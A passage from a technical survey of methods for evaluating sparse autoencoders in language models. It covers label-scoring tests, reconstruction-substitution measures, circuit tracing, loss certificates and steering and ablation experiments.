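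In simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the judge predicts an activation strength for every token. A label needs more detail to score well on simulation than on the other methods. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge couldn't tell which part of the address would activate the latent. Researchers have usually run simulation only on activating passages, so a label that is too broad may score only slightly lower. Simulation also uses at least five times as many tokens as detection or fuzzing. For 100,000 latents with 100 passages each, Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 and simulation $3,600 to $18,700.

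The judge can also write new text that should activate the pattern, and the researcher runs it through the network to check whether it does. This generation test doesn't depend on finding examples in a corpus. But the judge may think of only one kind of input, so a label can pass even if it misses several other kinds that activate the pattern. When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this with 300 labels for GPT-2 latents, the text written from a significant fraction of the labels didn't activate the latent.

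The median label for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. For the 32 most active neurons on each token, the medians were 0.62 and 0.59. These results favour SAEs over neurons, though Tigges and colleagues later got much better results on an easier detection test with neuron descriptions that cover only extreme activations.

### A label that passes the easy test

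EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier with a precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) and a recall (the share of real activations that the label predicts). Its example is a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

Suppose the latent fires strongly after "don't" and weakly after "won't", and that the judge applies every label perfectly. An easy test has 50 strong activations and 50 random passages, none of which contains "stop". A full test adds 50 weak activations and 50 near misses, such as passages about a bus stop. These are the results for two possible labels:

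| Label | Test | Active, predicted | Active, missed | Inactive, false alarm | Inactive, correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | Easy | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| The word "stop" | Full | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 67% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | Easy | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | Full | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 50% |

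Both labels look perfect on the easy test, but the near misses show that "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and the weak activations show that "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Random passages rarely include near misses, because most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text. To get harder negatives, Delisle and Tan add up to 50 passages in which the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar direction does.

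Precision also depends on how common the pattern is. Suppose a latent fires in one passage in 1,000, and its label matches every such passage but also 1% of inactive ones. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, precision is 99%. On ordinary text it is about 9%, because there are about ten false matches for every real activation. Anyone who plans to monitor a model with a label should therefore measure precision on text with the natural mix of active and inactive passages.

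### When the latent has gaps

A failed prediction can mean that the label is wrong or that the latent doesn't fire reliably on its own concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these two causes by leaving out the label. Its method gives GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, has it write ten similar ones, and counts how many of the new passages also activate the latent.

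They tested an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new passages seem to have been fair tests, because human raters judged that 79% of those that failed to activate the latent were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for held-back real examples. Latents were also less reliable on average in larger dictionaries, as one would expect if larger dictionaries have more feature absorption.

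The true share of unreliable latents may be higher than this 6%, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents that were rare or that stopped firing when they shortened the passages. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in dictionaries of this size and probably left the simpler ones.

### How stable the scores are

A label's score should depend on the latent and the label, and not much on which passages the researcher sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the source of text, the random sample, the labelling model or the wording of the label. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%.

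Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the scores of individual latents varied. The ten latents with the best detection scores in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as would be expected by chance. Detection was still the most stable score overall. Fuzzing scores changed considerably even when the researchers only paraphrased the label.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding of Paulo and colleagues that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, because a score can track human judgement on average and still be noisy for a single latent. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only 320,000 tokens from each source, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million, so many latents probably had few examples to sample from. Because of this noise, it makes sense to repeat the test with a new sample before choosing a latent for its high score, and to distrust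 small differences between SAE designs.

Repeating the test won't reveal a mistake that the labelling model and the judge share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore has three different models label each latent, compares the labels, and directs a person to the cases most worth checking. The person looks at the examples before reading the labels, then decides whether the labels missed a spelling pattern, missed the context, or had no coherent pattern to find. The person also compares latents with similar directions. In one pair from Gemma-2-9B, both latents fired on tokens starting with "sta". A label about "sta" could score well for each latent against random passages, although neither latent covers the whole concept.

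### Labels for what a pattern does to the output

All the tests so far concern the input. EleutherAI found a latent in a Pythia model that fired on an apparently random mix of function words and punctuation, but had a simple effect on the output. It promoted words such as "she" and "her". A label based on its inputs would be either wrong or very long.

The cheapest way to find such an effect uses only the weights. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix *W*_U, which turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Applying it to a latent's decoder direction *d* gives

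scores = *W*_U Norm(*d*)

and the highest scores belong to the tokens that the latent promotes most directly. A labelling model can then summarise these tokens. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared this method with labels based on activating passages. They also tried amplifying the latent on random prompts and listing the tokens whose scores changed most.

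Each label was tested against the output by amplifying its latent while the network continued prompts such as "I think", then doing the same for two random latents. A judge picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream latents in Gemma-2 2B, the judge was right for 49% of the labels based on activating passages and 57% of those based on the unembedding matrix. Labels based on activating passages predicted inputs better. When the labelling model was given both kinds of evidence, 67% of its labels passed the input test, about 10 points more than with activating passages alone.

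Input and output labels can complement each other. One latent fired on text about business and competition and promoted words about war, which makes sense for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the labels of 100 latents by hand. The input and output labels were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output label was more general or described another aspect of the same pattern.

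Output labels also helped to activate latents that had seemed dead. Prompts based on the promoted tokens activated 62% of the "dead" residual-stream latents tested and 9% of those for MLP layers. Most of the latents that fired needed only a start-of-text marker and one other token. These results are good evidence that the latents can fire, but weak evidence about what they do in ordinary text.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights to estimate how many latents have an output role of this simple kind. They counted a latent if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models qualified. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none qualified in the early layers and more than half did in the last. The exact shares depend on the cutoffs they chose, but the trend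 across layers barely changed when they varied these. When they compared the encoder weights with the network's input tokens instead, the trend reversed. Input-based labels are therefore a natural first choice for early layers of a network like Llama, and output-based labels for late ones.

Many latents fit neither description. For example, a latent may affect which earlier tokens the next attention block attends to without promoting any particular word. Paulo and colleagues also found that latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more predictable effects on the output, so a low score on an input test doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless.

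### Comparing how well SAEs and their base models separate concepts

If a dataset already has categories, researchers can test how differently a unit responds to each one without writing a label. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did this for SAE latents and for the individual entries of the base model's hidden vector. For *k* categories, let *f*ᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activations on category *i*, *M* the average of these distributions, and *H* the entropy, a measure of spread. The separability score is

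*D* = √{ [*H*(*M*) − (1/*k*) Σᵢ *H*(*f*ᵢ)] / log₂ *k* }

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Two flat distributions that share half their range score 0.71. These are the averages for Gemma-2-2B:

| Categories | Base model | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
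| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The SAEs score higher on every dataset, but some of this advantage may come from how the score works. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a score of 1 whenever all its activations belong to one category. A latent that fired only once in the dataset would get a perfect score, and units that rarely fire are much more common in an SAE than in the base model. The base model is also a weak baseline if the hidden vector is the residual stream, where individual entries have no special meaning.

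A unit doesn't need a single meaning to score highly either. A unit that fired weakly on sport, moderately on business and strongly on science would separate the three perfectly while responding to all of them. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) also notes that such a score needs external concept labels, so it can't detect a meaning that the dataset's categories leave out.

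Fereidouni and colleagues also used a simpler count that avoids some of these problems. They took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech and measured how many appeared in all four sets. The overlap was about 38% in the base model and 18% in the smaller SAE. The SAE's most active latents were more specialised, but many still responded strongly to every part of speech.

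## Replacing activations with their reconstruction

A dictionary can have thousands of well-labelled latents and still miss much of the information the network uses. To test the dictionary as a whole, researchers replace the original activations with its reconstructions while the network runs and measure how much the predictions change.

### The substitution test

The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on held-out text and record the probability of every possible next token.
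2. Run it again on the same text. At the chosen layer, pass each token's activation vector *x* through the SAE and replace it with the reconstruction *x̂*.
3. Let the later layers run as usual on the reconstructions, and record the new probabilities.
4. Compare the two sets of predictions.

There are three common ways to compare them. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the network's probability for the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both runs rank the same token first. The KL divergence takes in all the probabilities. If *p*ᵢ is the original probability of token *i* and *q*ᵢ is its probability after the replacement, then

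KL = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

This is zero only if the two runs agree completely.

The measures can disagree. Suppose the original probabilities for three tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probabilities after the replacement are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first token is the right one. The loss and the top token are unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.22. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL divergence for this reason. But some of the differences it measures, such as a reshuffling of unlikely tokens, may be noise that doesn't need explaining, so it makes sense to report both the loss and the KL divergence.

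Reconstruction error is only a rough guide to how much the loss rises when reconstructions replace activations. Gao and colleagues found that for TopK SAEs with the same L0, the rise in loss followed the reconstruction error closely as the dictionary grew. But the same reconstruction error raised the loss less with TopK than with other designs, and the relationship did not always hold when they changed *k* after training. Outlier tokens weaken the relationship further. Handling the dominant direction separately, as Delisle and Tan recommend, cut the rise in loss by up to 44% at the same L0, even though explained variance was already nearly perfect.

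### How "loss recovered" flatters

A rise in loss is hard to judge without a scale. Many studies therefore report the loss recovered, which compares the reconstruction with a baseline that destroys the layer's information, usually by setting its activations to zero:

loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*_original)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 12.0, and the reconstruction gives 2.2. The loss recovered is 9.8/10, or 98%, even though the loss has risen by 10%. Zeroing the residual stream removes almost everything the network has computed so far, so the denominator is large and even a poor reconstruction scores above 90%. In this example, a loss of 3.0 would still count as 90% recovered.

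*SharedSAE* (2026) uses a baseline that replaces the activations with their average instead of zero. If that raised the loss only to 6.0 in the example, the same reconstruction would recover 95%. This baseline is more demanding, but the score still depends on how badly the network does without the layer. To tell from a loss-recovered figure how much the reconstruction raised the loss, readers need both the original loss and the baseline loss.

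### Damage as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much training compute would produce a network with the same loss as the one running on reconstructions. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zeroing the activations, but the resulting loss matched that of a network trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures can be right because the last small improvements in loss take most of the compute. If loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is training compute, a loss 10% above the original corresponds to 1.1^(−20), or about 15%, of the original compute. The reconstruction in the earlier example would therefore recover 98% of the loss but lose the equivalent of 85% of the training compute. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the difference is 0.5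 in both cases.

The conversion needs a curve of loss against compute for similar networks, which researchers outside the company that trained a model rarely have. The converted figure also doesn't mean the SAE has found only a tenth of the network's features. A network running on reconstructions may fail on different text from a network that had less training, even if their average losses are the same. For most studies, the simplest honest report gives the original loss, the new loss and the KL divergence, with the compute equivalent where a curve exists.

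### Why errors of equal size do unequal damage

Gurnee tested whether the harm comes only from the size of the reconstruction error. For each vector *x* in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, he picked a random point at the same distance from *x* as its reconstruction. Across 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrunken codes didn't explain the gap. Errors building up over the text didn't explain it either, because reconstructing a single token still changed the predictions more than twice as much as a random change to that token. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

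Part of the reason is geometric. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a random error typically puts only about 1/28 of its length (1/√768) along any particular direction that a later layer reads. But if an SAE misses a feature entirely, the whole error points along that feature's direction. Later layers may also ignore very small readings, which would filter out a random error spread over many directions but not an error concentrated in a few.

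Comparison with random points can therefore make SAE errors look unusually harmful. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used random directions that match the way real activations vary. Against this baseline, the errors of ordinary SAEs looked close to normal. Gurnee's result more likely reflects networks' sensitivity to the directions in which their activations usually vary than a special defect in SAEs. Either way, a reconstruction error that looks small can do a lot of damage.

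Lee and Heimersheim also studied end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's predictions. These SAEs' reconstructions are often far from the original vectors but change the predictions little. When the researchers lengthened these error vectors, the effect on the predictions stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Training on predictions seems to move the error into directions that have little effect on the predictions unless the error is too long.

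### What the reconstruction leaves out

If the error were pure noise, the original vector would say nothing about it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error from the activation vector, which splits the error into two parts:

*x* − *x̂* = *Bx* + *r*

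They call *Bx* the linear error and the remainder *r* the nonlinear error. They fitted *B* on 150,000 vectors and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error. A linear formula also predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, so some tokens are consistently harder to reconstruct. Larger SAEs mostly had high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

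Features missing from the dictionary would produce linear error. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength, and a linear map can estimate both from *x*. Consistent with this, larger dictionaries at the same L0 had less linear error in the middle layers, while the nonlinear part stayed about constant. At other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly. If the middle-layer trend continues, enlarging the dictionary will never remove the nonlinear error there, which could help explain the error floor that Gao and colleagues found.

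Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs failed to explain about 54% of the variance in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error, and latents from the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretation. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features. Leaving out the nonlinear part also harms the network's performance. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the network's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

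Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best codes, while keeping the dictionary fixed, reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Training on narrower text reduces the linear part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text only, and their errors were smaller and more purely nonlinear than those of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. This suggests that much of the linear error comes from using one dictionary for all kinds of text.

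Researchers often call the remainder "dark matter". Shi and colleagues point out that papers use the term for several different quantities, including the total unexplained variance and the part that no linear map predicts. So two "dark matter" percentages may not be comparable.

### Replacing every MLP block

To study how latents in different layers work together, researchers have to replace the activations in several layers at once. Each replacement changes the input to later layers, so their dictionaries receive vectors unlike the ones they were trained on, and the errors build up.

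In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to replace every MLP block in an 18-layer research model, leaving the attention blocks running normally. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for this model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%.

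The 18-layer replacement model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes both easy tokens and the original's mistakes. Small errors in individual layers can add up quickly to produce this rate. If each of the 17 MLP replacements preserved the top token 96% of the time, and the failures were independent, all 17 together would preserve it 50% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

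A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They calculate the difference between the original MLP output and its reconstruction at every layer and token, and add it to the reconstruction as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their original values. The local model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the latents explain anything.

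The team measured how much the added errors influence the model's answer. In their diagrams of a computation, each error is a node that affects later nodes but has no inputs. They trace influence on the answer backwards until it reaches either the prompt's tokens or an error node. For one prompt that the model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence came from the prompt's tokens and the rest from error nodes. When each layer had its own transcoder, only 37% came from the tokens. For a disguised request for malware, which Claude refused, nearly all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because unusual prompts are often the ones that matter.

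A local model could also give the right answer through a different mechanism from the original model's. To check this, the team made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the similarity fell over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. The explanations are therefore more trustworthy for effects a few layers away than for effects that pass through many layers.

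The sparsity penalty can lead cross-layer transcoders to skip intermediate steps in a computation. Suppose a network computes B from A in one layer and C from B in a later one. A single latent for A can write both B and C directly, which saves a latent and lowers the penalty but hides the fact that the network computes C from B. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network whose computation is known, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues describe another possible case. On a prompt about capitals, separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not.

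### A certificate for one layer

The substitution test measures damage on a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn such measurements into a mathematical guarantee. Their certificate is an upper limit on the original network's average loss on new text, calculated by way of the SAE. It holds with 95% confidence:

*L*(network) ≤ *L*(SAE) + *g* + Δ*η* + *s*

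Here *L*(SAE) is the measured loss when the network runs on reconstructions that use only latents found in a separate calibration sample. The gap *g* is the average absolute difference between the losses with and without the reconstruction. The mismatch rate *η* is the share of test samples that need a latent missing from the calibration sample. The largest possible difference in loss is Δ, and *s* is a margin for sampling error that shrinks as the test sample grows.

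For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 test sequences, the limit in bits is

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92

The certificate counts as informative if this is below the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. Certificates for one layer each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B passed, even in a stricter version that allows for every possible set of latents of the same size.

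The guarantee assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from the same kind of text as the new text, here 32-token pieces of English web pages, and that the network and the SAE stay fixed. It also requires a bounded loss, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the network's predictions half and half with uniform guessing. They allow every SAE only 64 active latents per token, although the Llama SAE was designed for 192. The certificates remained informative when they replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but failed on completely random tokens.

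On Llama-3-8B, the result depended strongly on the layer. The original loss was 5.29 bits, and the last column gives the lowest limit that any amount of test data could reach:

| Layer | Loss with reconstruction | KL divergence | Top-token agreement | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 12.05 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 7.70 | 15% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.93 | 18% | 17.05 |
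| 20 | 8.73 | 3.87 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.96 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 1.11 | 67% | 7.17 |

With these SAEs and settings, none of the layers up to 16 can be certified. Layer 20 can pass even though the network running on its reconstructions agrees with the original on only 36% of top tokens, so passing doesn't require close agreement. Testing the network directly gives a much tighter limit on its loss, about 5.5 bits, so the certificate adds nothing to what we know about that loss. It does show whether the SAE preserves enough to support any such limit, but the measurements in the table are more informative than a pass. None of this shows that the latents have a meaning or that the network uses them individually.

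Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also followed the errors through the later layers. Errors from layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two blocks, while errors from layer 24 onwards started small and stayed nearly flat. The damage from early layers therefore comes from worse reconstruction as well as a longer path to the output. In GPT-2 Small, however, the choice of layer made little difference. The limit of 64 latents probably accounts for some of the damage in Llama, because allowing 128 at layer 30 cut the test data needed for the stricter certificate from about 5,000 sequences to 1,000. Anyone relying on a published SAE should run the substitution test at the layer and L0 they plan to use.

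## Changing one pattern and watching the output

The substitution test replaces everything at a layer at once, so it can't show which patterns the network relies on. To find out, a researcher changes one pattern, leaves the rest of the activation vector alone and lets the later layers run.

### Why a predictive pattern may do nothing

A pattern can predict the output perfectly and still have no effect on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two numbers. Suppose a layer's vector is (*X*, *X*) on every ordinary input, and the next layer reads only the second number. The output rises by 1 whenever the first number does, so a probe on the first number predicts the output exactly. But adding 1 to the first number alone does not change the output. Observing the model on ordinary inputs would not reveal this, because the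 two numbers are always equal there.

Something similar happened in Gemma-2-9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked latents by how their activations vary with the answer, but removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large as the first. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

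### Ablation, steering and swapping

Let *z* be a latent's code on the current token and *d* its decoder direction. The usual interventions replace the activation vector *x* as follows:

| Intervention | New activation vector | Effect on the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | *x* − *z* *d* | Removes its contribution |
| Mean ablation | *x* − (*z* − *z̄*) *d* | Sets its code to the average, *z̄* |
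| Steering | *x* + *α* *d* | Adds a fixed amount, *α* |
| Clamping, a form of steering | *x* + (*c* − *z*) *d* | Sets its code to a chosen value, *c* |
| Swapping | *x* + (*z*′ − *z*) *d* | Gives it the code *z*′ from another input |

All of these edits keep the part of *x* that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Editing the reconstruction instead would mix the latent's effect with the damage from reconstruction error. For a direction of length 1 that didn't come from an SAE, *z* is the dot product *d*·*x*. If a pattern needs several directions, put them in the columns of a matrix *Q*, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Swapping in their values from another vector *x*′ then gives

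*x* + *QQ*ᵀ(*x*′ − *x*)

Ablation tests whether a pattern is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. Steering tests whether the pattern is sufficient, meaning that adding it produces the behaviour where it wouldn't otherwise occur. The word-replacement tests of Wu and colleagues and the "rabbit" and "mouse" rhyme test were both steering tests. Swapping is a narrower test of sufficiency. It tests whether one value can change the answer while everything else comes from the original input.

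A pattern can pass a test of sufficiency but fail a test of necessity if another pattern can also trigger the answer on its own. The opposite happens if the answer requires both patterns together.

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known steering results are from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues clamped latents in Claude 3 Sonnet to multiples of their highest observed activations. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

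The programming examples are more informative because their labels lead to more precise predictions. One latent fired on many kinds of mistakes in code but not on typing errors in English prose. When the researchers clamped it to 3 times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. At −5 times the maximum, the model responded to code containing a bug with the output that the corrected code would have produced. Another latent fired on functions that add numbers. With this latent clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model was asked about a function that multiplies 1 by 2. It answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

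The team had based the labels only on text that activated the latents, then steered on text where the latents were inactive, so the labels did predict something new. But all of the steering settings were outside the normal range. Some were negative, which the code of a latent with a ReLU never is, and the positive ones were at least three times the observed maximum.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

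*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses swaps to test whether a method can isolate one fact about an entity from the others. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each.

Suppose a method has found a feature for a city's continent. A researcher takes the feature's value from "Tokyo is a large city" and substitutes it at the last token of "Paris" in two prompts. "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia" instead of "Europe", while "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French". If the second answer changes to "Japanese", the feature contains more than the continent.

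The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the new entity's value. The isolation score is the share that leave another attribute as it was, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two:

disentangle = (cause + isolation) / 2

For example, if swaps change the continent 80% of the time, preserve the language 90% of the time and preserve the country 50% of the time, isolation is 70% and the overall score is 75%.

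These are some of the overall scores on Llama2-7B, in per cent, each from the best layer:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task version | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Distributed alignment search learns a set of directions by training on swaps paired with the desired answers. The multi-task version also trains on prompts where the answer should stay the same.

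A swap that did nothing would score 0% on cause and 100% on isolation, or 50% overall, as long as the model answers the original prompts correctly. The SAE scored slightly below 50% overall, which is hard to interpret without its separate cause and isolation scores. Its score was low partly because its swaps went through an imperfect reconstruction, which can disturb any answer. The SAE was also small by current standards, with 16,384 latents trained on 100,000 sentences per entity type.

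Some attributes may not be separable. Even the multi-task method couldn't fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude.

### Ablating sets of latents

Most behaviours depend on many patterns. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the SAE latents that matter to one behaviour in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Let *m* measure the behaviour, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is". The effect of swapping one latent's code from *z* to *z*′ is

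effect = *m*(with *z*′) − *m*(with *z*) ≈ (∂*m*/∂*z*)(*z*′ − *z*)

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for each latent. The approximation on the right estimates the effect of every latent with two forward passes and one backward pass. Because it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two values.

They tested the resulting circuits for subject-verb agreement using faithfulness and completeness, two measures that Arora and colleagues later used for neurons. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness whether it is necessary. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, and ablating only a few of them eliminated it. Accounting for half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 of them.

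Much of this gap comes from the choice of baseline. Arora and colleagues later corrected this by using the neurons inside the MLP block. The latent circuits also kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, so the circuits relied partly on components that had no label.

A second experiment tested whether the labels were useful. The team trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They found 67 latents that contributed to its decisions, read the contexts in which each one fired, and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The table shows percentage accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions on this set should match gender about 50% of the time.

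| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Ablated, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The researchers chose what to remove without any data that separated gender from profession. Using such data to choose 55 latents to remove gave the same accuracy for professions but lower accuracy for the worst group. This is good evidence that the labels described what the latents did in this classifier, though it covers only one task in a tiny model.

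### A protocol for intervention tests

Steering results are easy to overinterpret because almost any large change to the activations will do something. A careful test goes like this:

1. Write down the expected change, the prompts and the output measure before running anything.
2. Record the pattern's normal range, then test several strengths in both directions, starting inside that range.
3. At each strength, measure unrelated behaviour as well as the expected change.
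4. Repeat the test with many random directions that move the activation vector equally far.
5. Confirm the result on prompts that played no part in choosing the pattern.

The right steering strength differs widely between latents. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a latent about coffee and health steered well at a strength of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8, while other latents had no effect below 10. Stronger steering also does more damage to the output. In *ScopeSAE*, raising the strength from 10 to 20 increased the perplexity ratio, a measure of how much less predictable the text became, from about 1.4 to 2.3. The share of tokens where the model's first choice stayed the same fell from above 72% to below 62%.

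Testing several strengths can also lead researchers to change a pattern's label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that fires on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. When the latent was amplified, that share fell to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, although amplification should have kept it high. At 500, a contemplative, philosophical voice often replaced the disclaimer.

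Much of that text was also damaged. A standard check for endless repetition found no failures at a strength of 500, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal range of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Suppressing a similar latent in Gemma-2-2B reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and made every answer use a collective "we", with almost no loss of variety. A single test at one strength would not have shown this second effect.

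To assess side effects on unrelated behaviour, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) suggests measuring whether steering has a consistent effect across contexts and how far that effect spreads to other latents.

Random directions used as controls need the same total length as the edit. Adding three directions at right angles, each at a strength of 200, moves the vector by 200√3, or about 346, so a random direction at 200 would be too weak. Random directions can also damage the output. In Qwen, large ones reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so the comparison should cover the kind of change as well as its size.

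### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An intervention can produce the expected answer by pushing the activations into a state that no input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every individual value is normal. Suppose a network's vectors always lie within distance 1 of the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin.

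Suppose a later unit fires only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. Their sum never exceeds 1.41 on real inputs, so the unit never fires on them. At (1, 1) the sum is 2 and the unit fires. If that unit happens to promote the expected answer, the swap appears to confirm the hypothesis, even though the network never uses the unit on real inputs.

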